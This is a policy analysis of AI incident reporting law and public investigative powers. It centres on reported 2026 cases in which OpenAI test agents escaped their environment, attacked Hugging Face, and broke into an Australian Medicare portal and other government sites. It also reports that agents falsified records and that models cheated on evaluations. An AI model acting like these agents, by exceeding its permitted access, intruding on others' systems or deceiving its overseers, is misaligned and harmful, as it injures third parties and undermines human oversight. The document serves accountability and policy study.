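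The law also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If the baseline is what the developer believed before the incident, the attack probably counts, because OpenAI had not expected its agents to escape and attack another company. If it is the risk the model already posed, a developer that had rated the model as a highly capable hacker could argue that the incident only confirmed its assessment. The second reading is perverse because incidents involving the most dangerous models would be the least likely to count as reportable.

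The law also requires the model to use deception "in a manner that" demonstrates the increased risk, so the same conduct must be both deceptive and dangerous. The best evidence of deception is the falsified records, which were minor. The attack is the best evidence of danger, but most of it did not involve deceiving OpenAI. A prosecutor could argue that the whole episode was a single course of conduct, but a court might not accept this. On the facts now public, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the attack, although that conclusion is less certain than it looked in July.

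The deadlines would also have depended on what OpenAI knew and when. If it discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, California's 15-day deadline was 4 August, two weeks after the company's public disclosure. A 72-hour rule would have required the report by 23 July. But the falsified records may have been what made the incident reportable, and OpenAI may have first learned of them from the outside investigators, whose last visit ended on 16 August. In that case, California's deadline could have been as late as 31 August, after the investigators had published their findings.

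### What OpenAI and the state said

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the state had said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. A court could disagree, but only if the Attorney General brought a case.

OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident had fallen outside the existing rules on disclosure and enforcement. The Office of Emergency Services may still have received a report, since a company can report as a precaution, as OpenAI did to the EU's AI Office, and reports to California are confidential. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company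 had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has become more critical of it. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong, and that he had worked with Newsom to produce a meaningful one "that he would sign". By September, according to Pho, Wiener thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the broader bill Wiener had written a year earlier, instead of vetoing it.

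SB 53 itself became narrower as it moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing two days before the session was due to end, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. They include limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier wording might have covered the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, even though nobody was hurt.

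In September, OpenAI also called for national requirements that would include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). All three state laws already let a developer comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule that the state has approved. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time, but California and Illinois would not. If Congress created a federal system, that system's definition of an incident could therefore matter more than the states' deadlines.

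### Having to know before reporting

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition is circular. A developer has to report only if its model was deceptive and the incident demonstrated increased risk, but often nobody can establish either without an investigation. If the developer doesn't owe a report until it finishes investigating, the authorities won't learn of the incident until then.

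The Hugging Face case shows how long this can take. OpenAI knew on 20 July that its agents had attacked another company. The public evidence that agents had falsified records came more than a month later, from outside experts whom OpenAI was not required to invite. Another developer could stop the agents, fix the flaw and close the case without reading the transcripts closely enough to find any deception. The definition gives a company that is reluctant to report a reason not to look, because a company that never discovers a reportable incident does not break the reporting rule.

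Limiting most of SB 53's incident categories to cases where someone has already been harmed also fits poorly with the law's purpose. The legislature's findings describe timely reports as a way to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, which would often be before anyone is hurt. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma for policymakers: regulating early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting for evidence could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, but three of its four categories produce it only after someone has been harmed, when the authorities may well have heard about the incident anyway.

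The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois resolves part of the objection, because a developer there will not need proof of deception, only facts that make it reasonable to believe deception occurred. But the developer must still have reason to believe that every element is met, including the increase in catastrophic risk. On 20 July, OpenAI had good reason to believe that its agents had broken into another company, but it is doubtful that OpenAI had equally good reason to believe that they had deceived it in a way that made mass harm more likely.

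Arnold and Llerena would instead base the reporting duty on what officials or the public could learn from the incident. Reportable incidents would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking or biology, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would be reportable even if it did no harm. Regulators could refine the list as they learned which events matter, and could demand more detail after a serious incident. In the Hugging Face case, that detail might include how secure the test environment was, what incentives the agents had, and whether there were earlier warning signs.

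### The case for a narrow definition

The most obvious reason for lawmakers to keep the definition narrow was the cost to companies of complying. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it aimed not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, and business groups opposed the bill even after it had been narrowed. Writing the report takes little work, since it has only four parts. Deciding whether to send one takes more, because engineers and lawyers have to examine each doubtful case. A broader definition would give them more cases to examine, but each could take less work if the test were simpler. It is easier to establish that an agent entered another company's systems than to work out whether it was being deceptive.

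The risk of false alarms is a stronger argument against requiring more reports. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If every such attempt were reportable, the Office of Emergency Services would receive many unimportant reports and might overlook an urgent one. LawAI warns that the office and the Attorney General need access to specialist expertise to assess even the incidents the law covers now. Singer and colleagues treat sorting reports as one of the main decisions California faces, but they also conclude that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An agency that can't yet sort so many reports has good reason not to ask for them, although it could also recruit more experts.

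Companies might also test their models less thoroughly if they had to report everything they found to the government. The fourth category therefore excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. That exclusion is worth keeping, because a developer that tries to make a model lie in order to study how it lies should not have to report each success. To protect testing, Arnold and Llerena also suggest that the law could set a minimum standard for it, so that companies could not avoid reports by testing less, and could let companies combine and anonymise their findings.

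California could collect such results through summaries it already requires. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The legislature could require these summaries to include routine misbehaviour in tests, and require individual reports only for incidents that affect someone outside the company. This would keep the number of urgent reports low while still informing the state about the rest.

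OpenAI's proposal is close to this. Constantin says it would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition does not depend on what the model intended or how much it increased catastrophic risk. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face as soon as OpenAI made the connection, and the word "could" suggests that it would also cover some failed attempts. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also presents the request as a response to the attack. A definition written for one incident may fit the next one badly. This one would exclude a person stealing a model's weights and an agent damaging another company's systems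 without threatening its confidential information.

It would also leave out the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that its staff found on 5 July. If that compromise had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

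## What happens after a notice arrives: the Australian Medicare portal breach

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme Medicare, to report that one of its models had got into a Medicare website. The Prime Minister's office and the officials who coordinate Australia's response to cyberattacks learned of this nine days later, a delay that a reporting deadline would not have shortened.

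Much of what happened inside the government is now public. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from these documents.

### How a research question led to a break-in

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of the breach. In June, the company was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

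The AI agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where anyone can download figures on health programmes, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

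Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started with a hacking test. This agent started with the kind of question an ordinary user might ask, so a developer that watched only its hacking tests would have missed it.

OpenAI also found activity by its agents at other Australian bodies, most of it less serious. The agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from a Victorian health reporting system, and obtained settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) puts the total at five or more federal and state government websites.

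### The timeline

Accounts of the breach give dates that differ by a day because of time zones. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email arrived in the early hours of 10 September, when it was still 9 September in the United States. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date (2026) | Event | Time since previous event |
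|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff first see the email | 35.5 hours |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real | about 3 days |
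| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | about 1 day |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber and AI officials learn of the breach | about 4 days |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | about 3 days |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 2 days |

Most of these entries come from the tabled documents. The 22 September contact comes from Guardian reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

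The detection delay was about 54 days and the notification delay about 29, for a total of 83 days. The widely reported figure of 84 is measured from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI may have recognised the breach shortly before 12 August, which would make the detection delay slightly shorter and the notification delay slightly longer.

The first major government decision was to set up a taskforce and a review, which Albanese announced on 24 September. T, measured to that date, was 97 days: 54 for detection, 29 for classification and notification, nine for receipt and five for the decision. Receipt took less than a tenth of the total, but those nine days would probably have passed even if OpenAI had sent the same email to the same address on the day it found the breach.

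The breach went undetected for so long because nobody was looking for it. OpenAI found it only when it rechecked old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. That review covered billions of runs, and by October it involved about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

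### Why the email took nine days to reach national officials

OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs about weaknesses in its systems, so the notice arrived among reports of flaws that mostly hadn't been exploited yet. On its page for these tip-offs, *Report a cyber security system risk*, the agency tells people to report cyberattacks instead through a form on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

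Albanese called this way of notifying the government "unacceptable", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had better ways to raise the breach. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention it.

The wording of OpenAI's email made matters worse by presenting the event as a "security vulnerability", the usual term for a flaw that someone should fix. OpenAI also wrote that its model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, so a careful reader could have worked out that an intrusion had already taken place. But the agency's staff started by testing whether the flaw existed. If they had treated the email as a report of an intrusion, they would have had more urgent questions, such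 as what the agent took and whether it had entered other agencies' systems. OpenAI could have helped with both questions and had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia took 12 days to ask.

Staff checked the inbox once a day, which explains only part of the first delay. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and nobody noticed it until Friday afternoon, 35.5 hours later. If staff had checked at the same time each day, it would have waited no more than 24 hours. On Thursday, they may have checked before it arrived, overlooked it or not checked at all.

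Staff began sorting the notice on Friday but did not start to validate the flaw until Monday. Services Australia's cyber operations centre works around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case through Monday night. They could presumably have done the same on Friday night if asked, but an unconfirmed flaw in a statistics website apparently did not seem urgent enough.

On Monday the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. On Tuesday, five days after the email arrived, his team confirmed the flaw and the agency notified the Signals Directorate, whose Australian Cyber Security Centre handles such reports.

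The news took about four more days to reach the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents, and the National Office of Cyber Security, which supports the coordinator. It took just as long to reach the AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists in what AI models can do. The delay suggests that neither Services Australia nor the Signals Directorate had a standing instruction to tell these bodies when an AI agent was involved. The flaw may not have deserved their attention as an ordinary vulnerability, but it mattered nationally because an American company's agent had exploited it without anyone telling it to. A system that ranks flaws by technical severity could easily overlook that.

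Services Australia was repairing its own server by 14 September. But it had no authority over OpenAI's testing and no responsibility for the state agencies whose systems OpenAI's agents had also reached. National officials needed to handle those problems but did not yet know about them.

Two changes would remove much of this delay with little effort or expense. An agency could acknowledge every notice within a day, so that a sender who heard nothing would know to call someone. It could also forward any AI developer's notice about its own agent on the day it arrives, before checking it. Forwarding unchecked reports from the public would give the recipients too many false alarms to handle, but a developer that admits its agent broke in is unlikely to be making it up.

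By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Many probably have fewer security staff than Services Australia, and some may have no one whose job is to read such an email.

### What the agent accessed

OpenAI and the government both say they have found no evidence that the agent obtained anyone's medical records. The accounts have otherwise changed, and OpenAI's later account describes a more serious incident than its first.

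| Date | Source | What the agent did, according to the source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI's email | Read parts of internal files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file; no evidence that it accessed credentials |
| 24 September | Albanese | Accessed public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server |
| 24 September | OpenAI's public account | Accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files |
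| 29 September | OpenAI's fuller statement | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |

On 24 September, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated the claim about written files as an allegation unsupported by OpenAI's published account. The email, which became public later, largely confirms Albanese's claim. OpenAI had told the agency two weeks earlier that its model had created a file, but left this out of its first public account.

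The change on credentials matters more because a security team normally replaces passwords or access keys as soon as it learns an intruder has taken them. The email gave Services Australia no reason to do that, and anyone who obtained a copy of the credentials could have used them if they still worked. OpenAI did not specify in its statement what the credentials gave access to, so the danger is hard to judge.

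Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was in New York, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the system had not been "in any way compromised" (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). It is fair to call the impact minor, since the agent seems to have taken mostly statistics, but the claim that the system was not compromised is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later admission that the agent ran commands on the server and took credentials. Albanese's claim is easier to defend. He said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network, though investigations were continuing (Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026)).

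### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the breach and the response. The company had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon gave the October inquiry the same explanation. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should use "all the right channels" to reach several parts of a government.

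The 29-day wait left a government server exposed. The flaw was still there when staff tested for it in September, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it. OpenAI could have warned the agency about the flaw in a sentence or two without understanding anything else about the episode. Waiting can help avoid errors, since a mistaken early notice may leave the recipient chasing an intrusion that never happened for days, but this email was still misleading about credentials.

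The company was also arguing for wider reporting duties at the time. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, at least nine days after its security team learned of the Medicare breach.

OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the breach, since it could probably have kept it secret. It has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It is rechecking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and has tightened the network restrictions on its research models. It has also offered money for Australia's cyber defences and plans a local response team. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic looked for similar cases involving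 Australian government systems and found none, so that promise is untested in Australia.

### The government's response and the law planned for 2027

The taskforce is investigating the breach, including whether it was illegal and whether existing laws are suited to AI agents. The government said it would seek urgent advice on referring the case to the Australian Federal Police. Government agencies are conducting a rapid review of how Australia responds to cyber incidents involving AI, and the government is separately reviewing its own IT and cybersecurity. The IT and cybersecurity review may do the most to prevent another nine-day delay if it examines both how agencies receive and forward notices and how well they defend their websites.

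The tabled messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. That is a normal concern for a government, but dealing with it may have taken up some of the five days between national officials learning of the breach and Albanese's announcement.

No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach. Australia's main reporting duties, like CIRCIA's, fall on the organisation that is attacked or holds the affected data. Its data breach scheme covers personal information, which the agent does not seem to have obtained. The critical infrastructure rules apply to the companies and agencies responsible for that infrastructure, and OpenAI was not responsible for the portal. An earlier proposal would not have required OpenAI to report either. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*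 describes possible powers to make outside organisations quickly disclose breaches that expose government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. The agent took no such numbers as far as anyone knows, and OpenAI caused the breach rather than suffering it.

The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Albanese has said lessons from the breach will inform it. Mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents is under consideration, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. A duty on developers to report could have eliminated most of the 29 days OpenAI waited. To shorten the nine-day delay that followed, the law would also have to name a recipient staffed at weekends and require that recipient to tell the Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute immediately.

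## Public bodies that could investigate

Services Australia had no power to order OpenAI to hand over records or stop a test. To investigate an incident like the Medicare breach properly, a public body needs the power to compel evidence, staff who understand AI agents, and a way to examine the model. Someone must also be able to order the company to stop what it is doing. Most public bodies have only some of these.

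Covino and colleagues point out that no US federal law requires developers to report incidents involving their internal models. They expected officials to learn little about the Hugging Face attack through state AI laws and to depend on what OpenAI chose to disclose. But several public bodies have investigative powers that predate AI laws, and California has used them.

### Cyber agencies and police

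CISA could not use its subpoena power under CIRCIA to obtain the records of a developer whose agent attacked another company. An older power would not cover those records either. It lets CISA demand information, typically from an internet provider, to identify and warn the owner of a vulnerable system linked to critical infrastructure. CISA can send experts to help a private company that has been attacked, but only if the company agrees.

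CISA can issue binding orders only to federal civilian agencies. In early 2024 it gave them about two days to disconnect Ivanti remote-access products because attackers were exploiting flaws in the products. It could similarly order agencies to stop using an AI agent, but it couldn't order the agent's developer to end a test.

CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. Geller reported in September 2026 that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams. The new staff should help CISA check the reports it receives, but its work is defending networks, which is different from finding out why a model misbehaved.

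Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has strong technical staff and helps organisations respond to serious attacks. It is not a regulator, so it can't fine companies or order them to produce evidence. Victims may speak more freely to it as a result. Under a 2023 agreement with the UK's data protection regulator, the NCSC does not pass on what a victim tells it unless the victim consents.

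The FBI has much stronger powers to obtain evidence. Working with prosecutors, it can use grand jury subpoenas to demand documents. It can also search a company's servers if a judge finds probable cause to believe they hold evidence of a crime. In principle, a warrant could cover an agent's transcripts and even a copy of the model. Courts have also let the FBI intervene in attacks directly. In 2021, it removed malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of US computers, without asking the owners first.

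A criminal case needs a person or company to charge. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when someone accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, and no one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The FBI could have investigated at first, while nobody knew who was responsible. But as evidence grew that no person had directed the attack, the FBI would have found it harder to justify a warrant for the records that explain the attack.

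### AI institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The department created CAISI from the former US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, described it as industry's main contact in government, and told it to work through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give the earlier institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can't demand access to a model or require a developer to fix what it finds.

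The UK AI Security Institute has the same limits. It is not a regulator, according to the government paper that introduced it in 2023, and it relies on developers to let it test their models. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom study how to control AI agents that try to evade their developers. Few public bodies have staff better suited to working out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

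Both institutes have focused on models that developers plan to release, which would leave out the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Covino and colleagues want the US government to clarify that the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 applies as soon as a developer starts using a model internally.

An institute could also lend its experts to the police or a regulator that has the power to obtain evidence. But a developer might stop voluntarily sharing its models if the institute's findings could help a prosecutor. The government could reduce this risk by hiring separate experts for compulsory investigations, although few people have the skills and AI companies pay them far more than the government does.

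### The EU AI Office and national authorities

The EU AI Office comes closest to having everything an investigator needs. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to check whether the provider is obeying the law, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

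Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Taking a model off the market would not stop its developer from testing it in-house, as OpenAI was doing in July. A request to reduce the risk might apply to such a test, if the Act covers the model.

The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also do other work, such as supporting research and encouraging companies to adopt AI, which would leave far fewer available for an investigation. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information are an early test of whether it can use its new powers effectively.

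National market surveillance authorities have wide powers over high-risk systems. They can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and order a product off the market. The AI Act also gives them access to training data and, if other methods fail, source code. It requires the authorities to have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, but many countries had not named their authorities by the August 2025 deadline. These powers have almost nothing to apply to for now because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

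| Body | Can it compel evidence? | Can it examine the model? | Does it have the technical staff? | Can it order anything stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Only for narrow purposes | Only if the developer agrees | Strong on networks, but depleted | Only at federal civilian agencies |
| UK NCSC | No | Only if the developer agrees | Strong on networks | No |
| FBI | Yes, for a suspected crime | In principle, with a warrant | Strong on digital evidence, less experienced with models | Only with a court's permission |
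| US CAISI | No | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, but a small team | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Only if the developer agrees | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes, for models the Act covers |
| National market surveillance authorities | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for high-risk systems | Varies by country | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| California Attorney General | Yes | Through a court | Would probably have to hire experts | Only through a court |

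The two AI institutes understand models best but have no powers over developers. Police and state attorneys general can compel evidence but would need help interpreting it. In the United States, attorneys general have gone furthest in using those powers against OpenAI.

### California's investigation of OpenAI

On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to the company about the attack. That month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law.

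OpenAI's earlier restructuring into a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, according to KQED. His office opened a formal investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) and served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

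California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The full allegations, on which no court has ruled, are in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

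According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's technical report supports the second allegation, as it describes the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the tests continue.

The complaint is less consistent with the public record where it states that, by OpenAI's account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates an alert from the company's own monitoring to 19 July, the day before the two companies confirmed the link.

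OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By 16 October, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's report on four further incidents. The two figures may not be comparable, since an agent that briefly reaches the internet could be included in one count as a loss of control but be too minor for the other. Even so, the gap is a reason for a regulator to want the full list.

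California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give him information he had subpoenaed. The complaint says the company responded to the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations.

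OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying misbehaviour. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In the statement Boone quotes, Pusateri does not dispute the figure of 80 or address which documents OpenAI withheld.

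The subpoenas seem to have produced little new information. The complaint's account of the attack, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), relies on figures that Hugging Face and the METR and Redwood investigators had already made public. The count of more than 80 is the main exception. The state may hold evidence it has not yet used, since a complaint does not have to include everything.

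The investigation did not stop any tests either, and OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume training its most capable models. According to Headwaters Wire's summary, OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, the day after Bonta served the subpoena.

### Why California relied on consumer-protection and nuisance law

Bonta could make little use of SB 53 because the state had already said that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. So he turned to two much older and broader laws.

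The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. The complaint cites OpenAI's assurances that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to do the monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy. The state can therefore use a company's voluntary promises against it, even if no AI law required them. But a company that promises less is less exposed to these claims, so companies might publish less about their safety measures.

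Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue.

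A public nuisance is something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state can ask a court to order the defendant to end it without waiting for a disaster. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure and the public. If he wins, the judge could order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which no other US body in the table could do on its own authority.

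The nuisance argument is the riskier of the two. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling that made paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use despite knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment over opioids, finding that the state had extended nuisance law too far. OpenAI could argue that its agents are known to have harmed only a limited number of organisations, and that a risk of future attacks is too speculative to be a nuisance.

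The lawsuit also gives California better ways to get evidence. Each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. The state's experts could then study the transcripts or ask the court for access to the model. The process could take years, and OpenAI can challenge each demand as too broad or too damaging to its trade secrets.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, and they can't collect civil penalties.

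At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel documents and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Duball cites reports, published the day before Bonta announced his subpoena, that the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

### How accident boards work

A company being sued has strong reasons to say as little as possible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Its investigations are designed to find out what happened, without deciding who should pay.

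The NTSB has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, so it can criticise the department's regulators. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Its independence has limits, as President Trump showed when he dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and recordings, and issue subpoenas. They can also make the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to the investigation, which lets the NTSB use their engineers' knowledge. Companies cannot send lawyers or insurers as party representatives. The NTSB leads the work and writes the final report. In an equivalent investigation of an AI incident, OpenAI's researchers would help interpret transcripts, but the investigators would direct the work and decide which transcripts to read.

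The board determines the "probable cause" of an accident but does not assign legal blame. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use its investigators' factual findings. Victims can still sue, and regulators can still impose penalties. If the Attorney General, in consultation with the board's chair, finds that an accident may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. An AI board would need a similar rule for incidents that a person may have directed.

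The NTSB issues recommendations but cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it and explain any it rejects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has power over airlines, carries out many of the NTSB's recommendations.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried to adapt this model to computer security. President Biden ordered a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. The board published three reviews. The best known, from 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email accounts and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

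The board lacked much of what makes the NTSB effective. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Its members served part-time, and some worked for competitors of the companies under review, although members could step aside from particular cases. It also belonged to a government department and was created by executive order, which is easier to undo than a law.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees. This removed the members while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telephone companies. No successor with the same task appears to exist. Geller says CISA is setting up a new structure, but it is for coordinating with industry, not investigating it.

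### An accident board for AI

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The events of 2026 make the idea more practical because they show which powers such a board would need. A board with subpoena power could immediately have demanded the wider set of transcripts that METR and Redwood received only later. It could also have asked how the behaviour arose in training, a question that METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

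Plane crashes are rare and obvious, while AI agents misbehave often and most cases are trivial. The NTSB partly solves a similar problem by investigating minor accidents much less thoroughly than major ones. An AI board could limit full investigations to cases in which an agent harmed someone outside the company or escaped its developer's control, and analyse the rest in bulk.

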